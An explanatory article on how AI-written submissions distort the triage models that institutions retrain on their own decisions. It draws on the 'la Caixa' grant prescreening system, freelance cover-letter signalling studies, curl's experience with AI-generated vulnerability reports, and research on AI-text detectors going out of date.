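# Feedback loops when AI-written submissions train the AI systems that sort them

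## What a triage model is and how it learns from its own intake

A triage model is trained to score or sort incoming submissions so that an institution knows which to examine, fast-track or reject. Research funders run such models on grant proposals, employers on job applications and journals on manuscripts. Spam filters do the same job for email and have done it for longer. Institutions adopt these models mostly because they receive more submissions than their staff can read.

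An institution usually builds the model from its own records. It pairs each past submission with the judgment people made about it and trains a model to predict that judgment from the text. The model then influences which new submissions people read closely. Their decisions go into the records used to train the next version, so each version shapes part of the next one's training data.

This feedback loop is older than ChatGPT, but language models, the technology behind such chatbots, have changed the submissions that pass through it. Submitters (the people, firms or software agents that send submissions) can now produce fluent text at very little cost and revise it until it scores well. An institution's intake, meaning everything it receives in a given period, therefore includes machine-written text, some of it tailored to the institution's own model. When the institution retrains its model,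 it fits the model again on newer submissions and judgments, including this text, and puts the new version to work.

### Features, labels and errors

A submission is a single item that needs a decision, such as a proposal, a CV or a bug report. Its features are the measurable properties that the model uses as input. In older systems, engineers chose the features by hand, such as whether certain words appeared. In a language model, the features are long lists of numbers that the network computes from the text, and it is hard to say what any one number stands for.

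The label is the recorded judgment or outcome that the model learns to predict, such as a reviewer's score. During training, software adjusts the model until its predictions for past submissions come close to their labels. The finished model turns the features of a new submission into a score, for example the probability that the submission belongs to the weakest group. The institution then picks a cut-off score, or threshold, and treats submissions above and below it differently. The label is always a stand-in for what the institution wants to know. A funder wants to know which projects will produce good science, but it has records of what a few reviewers thought of the text.

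Triage models make two kinds of error. They can flag a good submission for rejection, which is a false positive, or let a weak one through, which is a false negative. (Studies that count acceptance as the positive result swap the two terms.) Moving the threshold for flagging reduces one kind of error but increases the other. False negatives are easier to find, because reviewers read the weak submission and give it a low score, which goes into the records. When an institution rejects a good submission on the model's advice, normally no one reads it further, so the records don't show that the rejection was a mistake.

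Institutions retrain triage models because the data the models receive comes to differ from the data they were trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. Let *x* be the features of a submission and *y* its label. In an input shift, the mix of submissions, P(*x*), changes, while the chance of a given label for a given text, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. This happens, for example, when a medical funder suddenly receives many proposals on a new virus. In a concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) itself changes, so the same features come to indicate something different about quality.

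As a made-up example of concept shift, suppose that half of a funder's proposals are strong, and that 80 per cent of the strong ones and 20 per cent of the weak ones have a polished methods section. A proposal with a polished section is then strong with probability 0.8. If a writing tool raises the weak applicants' share to 80 per cent as well, that probability falls to 0.5 and polish no longer helps to identify strong proposals, although nobody's science has changed. The inputs have also shifted, since 80 per cent of all proposals now look polished, up from 50 per cent. The funder could detect that shift by comparing this year's texts with last year's, but it needs fresh labels to detect that polish has stopped predicting strength, so it needs people to keep judging proposals of every kind.

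### The ”la Caixa” screen

The ”la Caixa” Foundation, a large Spanish charity based in Barcelona, runs a triage model whose workings are public in some detail. The handbook *Funding by Algorithm*, from the Research on Research Institute, includes it as a case study. Most of the other funders in the handbook's case studies use software for different jobs, such as matching proposals to reviewers at the Swiss National Science Foundation. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the ”la Caixa” model in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They are candid about its mistakes, but they work for the foundation and the two companies that supply the system, so they are describing their own product.

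The foundation's CaixaResearch Health call, which began in 2017, funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal with grants of up to €1 million. About 200 outside experts read the proposals remotely and score them from 1 to 8. Around 80 proposals go on to interviews. When the paper appeared, the success rate had only recently passed 5 per cent. The foundation wanted to spare its reviewers from reading the proposals least likely to reach an interview.

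The reviewers' scores supply the labels. Under the ”la Caixa” Foundation's guidelines for a sister call on health-care research, three experts score each proposal, the office normalises their scores and takes a weighted average, and a fourth expert may join if the three disagree widely enough to affect the outcome. For the biomedical call, the Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025 give 75 per cent of the weight to scientific excellence and impact and 25 per cent to the project leader and team. The triage model gets no personal or organisational information about applicants, so its input lacks most of the information behind the leader and team score.

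To train the model, the developers sort past proposals into three classes by score. In the 2023 call, the bottom class scored below 5.54, the intermediate class from 5.54 to 6.19, and the top class above 6.19. Two proposals a few hundredths of a point apart can therefore get different labels, although reviewers' rankings are not that exact. In the 2020 call, proposals' ranks changed by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the remote scores and the interview panels, though the panels had also met the applicants.

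Three language models read the full text of each proposal: BioLinkBERT, BioELECTRA, and a second BioLinkBERT fitted with an adapter, a small set of extra layers that are trained while most of the network stays fixed. All three are small networks that specialise in biomedical text, and they are used here only to classify proposals. Each model classifies the proposal independently, and the system flags it only if all three put it in the bottom class. In the 2022 trial, this rule flagged 116 proposals. A majority vote would have flagged 160, and a rule requiring only one model would have flagged 216.

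Carbonell Cortés and colleagues told the foundation's evaluators that the system uses statistical similarities between a new proposal and earlier ones, and that it may flag work that is merely unusual. The models apply no written criteria. To get some idea of what drives a flag, the developers rerun the models with one section of the text removed. In their published example, removing the section on ethical and social implications raised the proposal's score.

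Two "eligibility reviewers", experts who have served on the call's selection committees, then look at every flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes back into the pool for full peer review. The foundation tells them that wrongly rejecting a good proposal is worse than sending a weak one to review. The UK funder CRANE had no such step in 2026. Software removed half the applications to its cybersecurity call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). The backlash led CRANE to promise a second look at all of them (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

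### What the screen got right and wrong

In 2022 the foundation ran the screen in secret alongside its normal process. All 546 eligible proposals went to peer review regardless of how the models rated them, so the developers could later compare the ratings with the outcomes. The eligibility reviewers read the 216 proposals that at least one model had flagged by putting them in the bottom class, plus 13 that no model had flagged. They would have kept 30 of the 116 proposals that every model flagged, and the screen would have removed the other 86. None of the 30 reached the interview panels.

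One of those 86 won a grant, although all three models had put it in the bottom class and both eligibility reviewers had agreed. The reviewers also voted to discard one of the 13 unflagged proposals, which they would never have seen in a live run, and that one won a grant too. The screen clearly did better than chance, since discarding 86 proposals at random would have removed four or five funded projects at a success rate of 5 per cent. The two mistakes are still awkward for the design, because both projects read very differently from what usually succeeds in the call, and the human check exists to save such proposals. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that the experts and the models may overlook the same kinds of proposal.

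At a workshop after the trial, the evaluators also worried that knowing an algorithm had already rejected a proposal might bias their reading. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that evaluators in this position have an incentive to agree with the machine, and think this may explain the funded project that slipped through. They decided against hiding the flags because reviewers who did not know why they were reading a proposal would have to assess it in full. Some evaluators doubted that the savings justified the effort and suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the initial screening. The foundation declined, partly because immature proposals still made up about 30 per cent of those reaching peer review. By that estimate, the screen misses many immature proposals.

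The screen went live in 2023. It flagged 98 of 493 proposals. Eligibility reviewers reinstated 35 of them and confirmed the rejection of the other 63. One of the reinstated proposals reached a panel and failed there.

*Nature* later reported on the 2025 round, and the news digest Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reproduces the figures. The system flagged 122 of 714 applications. Reviewers reinstated 46 of these, and the foundation rejected the other 76. Of the 638 applications that went to peer review, 34 won funding. These figures are consistent with one another, but the report's description of the training data is less reliable. It says the model learned from successful applications, whereas the developers describe training it on past proposals and their scores, including low ones. A classifier with a bottom class needs examples of that class, so the developers' version must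 be right.

Reviewers overruled 26 per cent of the models' flags in the 2022 trial, then 36 per cent in 2023 and 38 per cent in 2025, when the screen was live. They may have grown more careful after seeing the trial's mistakes, or the flags may have got worse. The counts don't show which, because no one scored the proposals that the foundation rejected. Ines Bouzon Arnaiz of the foundation told *Nature* that the screen removes "proposals that have no chance of being finally selected", but there is a counterexample in the 2022 trial, the only published round in which every flagged proposal also went through peer review. A random audit of rejected proposals would show how common such cases are.

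### How a rejection becomes a label

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues plan to retrain the models every year, adding the proposals and scores from the latest call, testing several versions of the dataset and adjusting the class boundaries slightly. They stress that this works only while the proposal format and evaluation criteria stay stable. Otherwise the models learn obsolete criteria, a concept shift caused by the funder itself. The developers did not extend the screen to the foundation's innovation programme, which had too little data and too much variety in its formats and criteria.

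Live screening leaves a gap in the new data because proposals that the foundation rejects at this stage never receive a reviewer's score. The developers plan to count these proposals as bottom-class examples anyway, writing that they "will be representative of the bottom group despite having no score". They rely on the human experts who oversee the model to curate these data. The paper describes this rule as how the system will evolve and does not give the make-up of any later training set. On the published counts, the rule would supply 63 bottom-class labels from 2023 and 76 from 2025.

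The project that the 2022 screen would have rejected went on to win a grant. Because the trial was hidden, the project still went to peer review, where it drew mixed reviews, and then to a panel. Its text was then available for later training along with its reviewers' scores. In a live run, the same text would have entered the training data as an example of a proposal not worth reviewing, based on three models' output and two quick readings. The next version of the models would then have learned to flag similar proposals with more confidence. Most of the 139 rejections in the two live rounds may well have been correct, but under this rule nothing in the data distinguishes them from the mistakes.

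The screen also affects who applies. Under the 2025 rules, the leader of a proposal that failed at this stage could lead another the following year. The ”la Caixa” Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) instead bars leaders and principal investigators of proposals rejected at this stage in 2026 from leading one in 2027. The ”la Caixa” Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) keeps the ban for the next edition and extends it to anyone whose proposal scores below 6.00 in peer review, up from 5.50. A flag that the reviewers confirm therefore now removes a proposal from this year's pool and also keeps its leaders and principal investigators from leading one the following year. The developers' major concern had been that rejections could not be contested, yet the ”la Caixa” Foundation's 2025 rules allow no appeal.

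The foundation has published little about proposals written by language models. The 2024 paper considers someone who crafts a nonsensical proposal to get past the screen, and treats this as a small waste of reviewers' time, since peer review would catch it. It doesn't count machine-written proposals or test how the models score them. A fluent, plausible proposal from a language model is a harder problem than nonsense, because it may earn a respectable score and enter the training data with that score. The 2025 rules hold applicants responsible for their content whatever methods they used, and give AI tools as the example. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) lists a proposal-writing assistant and public access to the screening algorithm among the foundation's plans. Applicants with such access could test drafts against the model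 before submitting them.

The intake has grown since 2023, when the call drew 493 proposals. The 2026 call drew 800, of which 32 won funding, according to the ”la Caixa” Foundation's *80 proyectos para transformar el futuro de la salud* (2026). Language models may have contributed to the rise. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute, speaking about funders in general, say nobody can yet pinpoint how far AI use explains changes in the volume and quality of applications, though several recent studies make a link look likely. Their remarks are quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*.

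### The loop in five steps

The same cycle runs wherever an institution retrains a triage model on its own decisions:

1. **Submissions arrive.** Submitters send in the period's intake, and language models have written a growing share of it.
2. **The model scores.** It compares each new text with the past submissions in its training data, and the threshold turns the scores into flags.
3. **People decide.** They examine some submissions in full, glance at others and never see the rest, largely according to the flags.
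4. **Decisions become labels.** Full assessments yield scores, while quick rejections yield a default label or none.
5. **The institution retrains the model while submitters react.** Submitters learn what got through and rewrite, or drop out, so the new version meets an intake that the old one helped to produce.

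## How machine-written submissions change what the model reads

Institutions usually notice the extra volume first. Complaints to British public bodies have grown in number and length, and many public servants blame chatbots, according to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* (November 2026). It is hard to tell from a single report how much chatbots contributed, because demand for public services also changes with the economy, the rules and the news.

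Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected such reports systematically. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI agents, including ordinary chatbots, cause and that strains the service. For each of 12 countries and 13 areas of government, a language model with web search proposed services that AI use might be straining, which produced 2,288 candidates. Further model calls gathered and criticised the evidence on them, and one researcher made the final decisions. A case was kept only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to make, demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met these conditions. Officials asserted AI involvement in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the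 other 26.

Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In 87 per cent of the cases, the cause was legally sophisticated text that was easy to produce, while people still handled the rest of the process themselves. Text may account for so many cases partly because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not its help with a short online form.

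The study's design cannot show that AI caused the surges, or how large its effect was. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for services where someone had blamed AI, so they have no comparison group of similar services where people used AI and demand stayed flat. The figure of 84 out of 2,288 is not an estimate of how common flooding is, because the search misses services whose officials say nothing in public. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those series began to rise before ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news, and an agency with a backlog has reason to blame chatbots. The dataset is good evidence that many officials are receiving text they take to be machine-written, but it gives little indication of how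 much of their extra work that text explains.

One of the steepest increases in official figures comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator that handles complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus. It received 352,400 complaints in 2019, 994,000 in 2021, 1,657,600 in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) links the increases to language models and AI agents that "empower bad actors to flood the system", though complaints almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

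The growth is also uneven. Complaints about credit reporting made up 88 per cent of the 2025 total and had grown about 38-fold since 2019. By subtraction, all other complaints grew about fourfold. Language models should help people write complaints about mortgages as easily as complaints about credit reports, so much of the rise probably has a cause specific to credit reporting. The CFPB blames misuse of the process by "credit repair" and other actors. Credit repair firms charge people to get damaging entries removed from their credit records. They may well use language models, but we can't tell from the totals how much of the rise is due to credit repair and how much to language models. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* quotes a statement in which the bureau attributes the increase to many factors that sometimes overlap.

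The bureau also has an interest in describing the complaints as spurious. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that some consumer advocates and former employees think the bureau is discouraging people from complaining. The bureau has proposed cutting its complaints staff by 40 per cent from its early 2025 level. Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, in 40 per cent of the credit reporting complaints they received through the bureau, which is a high share if most of those complaints were spurious.

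When more submissions arrive, an institution depends more on its triage model, because the same staff can read only a smaller share of them. The higher volume would not alone make the model less accurate. In 21 of the 84 flooding cases, governments had already responded by introducing AI tools, mostly for single steps such as analysing public comments.

### Why effort made writing informative

A triage model loses accuracy when the text no longer contains information about its sender. Before language models, writing a careful, specific application took time, and people well suited to the job were more likely to spend it. Economists call this signalling, after a model Michael Spence published in 1973. The signal works because good candidates can produce it with less effort than weak ones, even if it isn't useful in itself.

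Suppose a freelance job would bring the winner a profit of $100, and a letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's chance of winning from 2 to 8 per cent. The letter is then worth $6 to the applicant. A strong applicant, who quickly sees what the job involves, can write it in $3 worth of time, while a weak one would need $9 worth. Only the strong applicants write tailored letters, so an employer who favours those letters chooses well. If a chatbot then cuts the cost to ten cents for everyone, all the applicants send tailored letters, and the employer can no longer use them to tell strong applicants from weak ones. Employers will eventually stop rewarding tailored letters, but applicants have little reason to stop sending them when each costs only ten cents.

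Real groups overlap more than this. Let *p* be the share of applicants who are strong, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of strong and weak applicants who tailor their letters. The chance that a tailored letter comes from a strong applicant is then

P(strong | tailored) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose a pool of 1,000 applicants has 200 strong candidates and 800 weak ones. At first, 70 per cent of the strong candidates and 10 per cent of the weak ones write tailored letters. Then a writing tool appears, and 60 per cent of those in each group who had not tailored their letters begin to do so.

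| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants who tailor | 140 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
| Weak applicants who tailor | 80 of 800 | 512 of 800 |
| Chance that a tailored letter comes from a strong applicant | 64% | 26% |
| Chance that an untailored letter comes from a strong applicant | 8% | 8% |

A triage model that flags untailored letters is still correct for 92 per cent of the letters it flags, so an institution that checks only how often its reviewers agree with the flags would not notice a problem. But the model now flags 312 letters instead of 780, which leaves 688 for people to read instead of 220. If staff still have time for only 220 and pick them at random, they will find about 56 strong applicants, down from 140.

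The result depends on who adopts the tool. Suppose that, among applicants who did not tailor their letters, 80 per cent of the weak ones adopt it but only 20 per cent of the strong ones do. An untailored letter then comes from a strong applicant 25 per cent of the time, and a tailored one only 19 per cent. A model trained on the old letters, in which tailoring indicated a strong applicant, would therefore favour the worse group.

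Many institutions relied on effort in this way, often without planning to. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, gathers evidence on fifty kinds of submission, including patent applications, insurance claims and letters to elected officials. Most of it concerns cost and volume. The loss of information is harder to measure because a researcher needs the text, the decision and some later sign of quality for the same submission. The freelance marketplace Freelancer.com records all three.

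### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers reply with a price and a brief written proposal that serves as a cover letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 63 after it.

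To measure how well a letter fitted its job, the researchers had a language model score it from 0 to 18 using nine questions, such as whether the worker had understood the task. They gave double weight to the five questions about tailoring and set those marks to zero if the letter was nearly a copy of another by the same worker. They measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the job post and sending the application, which averaged a minute and a half in the earlier period.

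Before ChatGPT, the letters largely fit Spence's model. The same worker's letters scored higher when the worker spent more time on them. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a score one standard deviation higher raised the worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67 did. Employers had good reason to value higher-scoring letters, since each extra point was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance that a hired worker would finish the job and receive five stars.

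In the later period, which for most of these comparisons means jobs posted after March 2024, the score was worth $14.85 to employers and no longer predicted five-star completion. Only 1,659 hires in the later sample have the necessary data, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Time spent on an application still predicted a good result, but employers could not see that time and could no longer infer it from the letters. Among letters from the platform's own AI writing tool, those that took longer scored lower.

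The letters' average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and the spread of scores widened, so the letters did not become more alike. Letters from the platform's tool averaged 11.9. A triage model built on the same nine questions would therefore have kept producing well-spread, confident-looking scores, with AI-written letters near the top, even after those scores had stopped predicting good work.

Galdin and Silbert also estimated how losing the signal affects hiring. They fitted an economic model to data from before ChatGPT, inferring each worker's ability and costs from prices and effort, and simulated the same market without letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent and the number of jobs filled by 1.5 per cent. Able workers tend to charge more, so they are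 hired less often when employers can compare little except prices. The simulation removes letters completely and gives employers nothing new in their place. Employers in the real market of 2024 still gave letters some weight, so these figures are better read as estimates of what happens when the signal disappears than as measurements of losses so far.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform over a shorter period around a single event. On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that writes a tailored letter. Employers could not see who had the button or who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs in two skill categories between January and September 2023. The measure of tailoring is simpler than Galdin and Silbert's. It compares the words in the letter and the job post, giving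 more weight to rare words.

Cui and colleagues compared changes among workers who had access to the tool with changes among those who did not. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and use raised it by 1.31. Workers whose earlier letters had been generic gained most, which narrows the gap that made the letters informative. Access also raised the chance of a callback, defined as the employer opening a private chat, by 5.2 per cent. They treat the callback result as suggestive, because plausible differences in trend between the two groups could account for it. In the November 2026 version of the paper, the estimated effect of use on callbacks is about 44 per cent, subject to the same doubts. Narayanan's list gives 51 per cent, based on an earlier version.

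The change across the whole market is clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 per cent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 36 per cent even for letters written without the platform's tool, so workers who still wrote their own letters got less credit for tailoring them. Employers gave 22 per cent more weight to a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, when choosing whom to contact, but not noticeably more when choosing whom to hire. They began giving tailoring less weight within the first month, and the drop was larger among employers who had recently hired on the platform.

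This second set of results compares the market before and after the launch, without a comparison market that the launch didn't affect. GPT-4 came out only five weeks before the tool and may have caused some of the change. The data also end five months after the launch, which leaves little time for slower adjustments to appear.

The two papers report different effects on hiring. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, fewer jobs are filled, wages are lower and the workers hired are weaker. Cui and colleagues find no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project. They suggest that work histories partly made up for the less informative letters. The results conflict less than they seem to, because a 1.5 per cent fall in hiring would be hard to see in weekly data, and a count of finished jobs is a poor measure of how good the workers were.

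Their main disagreement is about how much employers can learn from a work history. Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers can observe about a worker apart from the letter and the price, including reputation, accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. If so, employers who turn to reputation would recover very little of the information that letters used to provide, and newcomers would find it harder to get started. Galdin and Silbert's raw figures don't settle the matter. After ChatGPT's release, the hiring rate was 97 per cent of its earlier level, and the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, which is close to the simulated fall in wages, but the jobs and the applicants had changed as well. Settling the dispute would require measuring the ability of the people hired after the release, which neither paper does.

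Employers on Freelancer.com could change their minds within weeks, whereas a triage model keeps its old weights until someone retrains it. Even then, the model can rely more on other evidence only if it receives some. The ”la Caixa” screen gets no information about applicants, so it could not use their track records as these employers did. A research proposal contains much more than a 90-word letter that took 90 seconds, including a study design that an expert can check, and a chatbot's polish does not make a bad design good. AI writing should therefore remove less information from grant proposals than from freelance bids, though neither study can show how much less.

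### How the meaning of AI style reversed at curl

A useful feature became less predictive on Freelancer.com, but in software security, a feature that marked bad submissions came to mark good ones within about a year. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw to its maintainers, who decide whether the report describes a real vulnerability, an ordinary bug or nothing at all. Those decisions would be the labels for training a triage model.

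For years curl ran a bug bounty that paid from $500 for a minor confirmed flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, published figures showing that the bounty had drawn 520 reports in its first six years, of which 78, or 15 per cent, were real vulnerabilities. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text, but such reports were arriving faster. Many described nonexistent flaws in confident, well-organised prose. In May 2025 Stenberg compared the flood of reports to an attack on the project. He told Ars Technica that one giveaway was that "it's always such a nice report" (Purdy, 2025, *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting AI slop vulnerabilities*). According to the Brazilian technology site Manual do Usuário, he also said that curl had yet to see a valid report made with AI's help.

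According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg tried several remedies. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI on a form, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. The project closed the bounty at the start of February 2026.

By then some AI tools were finding real flaws, so the project was receiving both good and bad AI findings. AISLE, a security company, says its system produced 24 code changes and found five confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in the months before the bounty closed. AISLE is describing its own product, but it also cites Stenberg's praise for "a new breed of analyzer".

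The balance then changed very quickly. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to March, when curl returned to the reporting platform HackerOne after a short absence. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them showed signs of AI use. Of these reports, 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, a share that matched or exceeded that of 2024, before AI reports became common. A larger share of the remaining reports than before pointed to genuine bugs. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In his *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026, he counted eighteen vulnerabilities waiting for the next release.

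Closing the bounty may have helped by removing the financial incentive to send junk, but Stenberg thinks better tools are the main cause. He told the Swedish trade site etn.se, in *New problem*, that HackerOne had done almost nothing new that could explain the change, and that countless other projects had seen it too. When he asked on social media, people from Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and more than twenty other projects confirmed the trend. He calls that poll unscientific, and people with a similar story were the most likely to answer. Still, closing curl's bounty cannot explain what happened at Firefox.

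The quality of AI findings also remained uneven. In one batch of 45, Stenberg and the other maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. Three findings were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have introduced the flaw it described. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, produced 22 issues in a week. By the time of Stenberg's June email, curl had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

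Microsoft's queue seems to have followed a similar course on a larger scale. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, cites figures from Joe Miller's conference talk about running it. Submissions had risen tenfold, to about 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42 per cent and then fallen to 24. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem does not exist, so even at the lower share these reports would take at least 2,400 hours a month. There are also more than twice as many of them as all the reports Microsoft received each month before the surge. Ellis, who helped build the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, points out that obvious junk takes little time to close, but plausible reports that turn out to be empty take much longer and are hard to recognise from the writing.

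This is a concept shift, in the previous section's terms. By Stenberg's account, a report in a chatbot's style had almost no chance of being valid in early 2025. A year later it had about a 15 per cent chance, the same as any report before the flood. A triage model trained on a software project's 2025 reports would probably have learned that long, tidy, AI-sounding reports were junk, and it would have been right that year. If the project had used it unchanged in the spring of 2026, it would have flagged nearly every report as junk, including most of those behind the 50 or so vulnerabilities that Stenberg expected curl to publish that year. This is an inference from curl's experience, not a measured result. A model that also checked whether a report included a working demonstration of the flaw might have done better.

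Such a mistake would harm curl's users. Stenberg argues that ignoring real flaws because AI found them leaves people vulnerable, whatever one thinks of the technology. Attackers can use the same tools to find those flaws.

curl's maintainers went on reading AI-written reports, which is how they knew by April that these had improved. A project that labelled flagged reports as junk by default, as ”la Caixa” plans to do with the proposals it screens out, would have missed the improvement, and retraining would have strengthened the rule of 2025.

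## Why detectors of AI-written text go out of date

An institution can reject AI-written submissions on arrival instead of reading them as curl did, or it can remove them from its records before retraining its triage model. Both approaches require a detector, a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The best detectors recognise nearly all text from the models that supplied their training examples, but submitters soon switch to newer models.

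### Estimating a share and judging a single text

Estimating how much of a large collection is machine-written is much easier than identifying which texts are. Language models overuse certain words. Suppose that "meticulous" appears in 1 per cent of human sentences, 11 per cent of AI-written ones and 3 per cent of the sentences in this year's intake. If a share α of the intake is AI-written, then 3 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 11, so α is 20 per cent. But checking for the word is an unreliable way to classify any one sentence, because 89 per cent of the AI-written sentences lack it and humans wrote 27 per cent of the sentences that contain it.

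Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, uses many words at once. From texts of known origin, the method estimates the probability of each sentence *s* under human writing, P(*s*), and under AI writing, Q(*s*). It treats the collection as a mixture of the two and picks the α that maximises

Σ log[(1 − α)P(*s*) + αQ(*s*)],

summed over all sentences. On conference peer reviews blended in known proportions, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth. Light editing hardly registers. When a language model only proofread scientific abstracts, the estimated share rose by about one point, against about 50 per cent for restructured abstracts and up to 97 per cent for fully generated ones.

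The method put the AI-written share of the CFPB's complaints at 15.3 per cent in August 2023 and 17.7 per cent a year later. The number of complaints nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, so if these estimates are right, text without a chatbot's vocabulary grew almost as fast as text with it. That fits the suspicion that credit repair firms drove much of the growth. The share could also have levelled off because newer chatbots no longer used some of the words the method relies on.

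Another approach is to run a detector on every text and correct the total for its known errors. If the detector flags a share *f* of the collection, catches a share *t* of AI texts and wrongly flags a share *e* of human ones, the AI share is (*f* − *e*)/(*t* − *e*). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version, with error rates that vary by language and type of page. It estimates that 24 per cent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Pages from before 2022 help establish *e*, since people wrote nearly all of them. The value of *t* is harder to keep current because it depends on which language models people are using.

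A funder could use either method to notice that the proposals it receives have changed, but to reject or delete particular proposals, it has to judge each one individually.

### What a new model does to an old detector

The most thorough test of how detectors go out of date comes from Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 language model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. The versions came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and dated from June 2023 to August 2026. Each version reduced the abstract to bullet points, then expanded these into a new abstract.

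Nakajima and Mizuno then trained detectors on pairs of originals and rewrites, keeping a fifth of the papers for testing. They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate (here, the share of human texts flagged as AI-written) of 1 per cent on a separate set of human abstracts. They compared four ways of maintaining a detector, with each comparison limited to one vendor's models.

| Rewrites used for training | Share of rewrites caught |
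|---|---|
| The version under test | Median 99.9% |
| That version and all earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| Earlier versions only | At least 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| The vendor's first version only, with no updates | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later OpenAI versions, but 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |

The third row shows the situation an institution is usually in when a new model comes out, because people start submitting the model's text before anyone has collected examples for training. Most releases reduced detection only slightly. The two collapses came at the start of new model families, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Allowing 5 per cent false positives raised their detection rates only to 57.9 and 14.0 per cent respectively.

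Vocabulary accounts for much of the pattern. For each pair of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies in the two sets of rewrites, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of P and Q, this equals ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) is the sum of P(*w*) log₂[P(*w*)/M(*w*)] over all words *w*. It runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no shared words. Across the 253 pairs, a detector trained on one version tended to do worse on the other when the divergence was larger (rank correlation −0.85). The correlation was still −0.79 after adjusting for the time between releases, so that time does not explain it. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer diverged most from their nearest predecessors. An institution could therefore have a new model rewrite some old submissions and measure the divergence to find out early whether its detector needs retesting.

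Detectors also fail on text from older models. Those trained on text from OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2 per cent of GPT-4's rewrites, so an institution that trains its detector only on the newest model's text would miss submitters who still use an older model.

These detectors had the advantage of training on the same kind of text they later judged. Four public detectors without that training missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. The results cover only abstracts from one journal and one way of using a language model. Anthropic's models are not among the 23.

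### Covering every version at once

An institution with examples from all 23 versions could run 23 detectors side by side and flag any abstract that at least one of them flags. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, this caught at least 98.6 per cent of each version's rewrites but also flagged 11.9 per cent of human abstracts. Each detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human abstracts, and these abstracts only partly overlap between detectors. If the mistakes were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.99²³, or 21 per cent.

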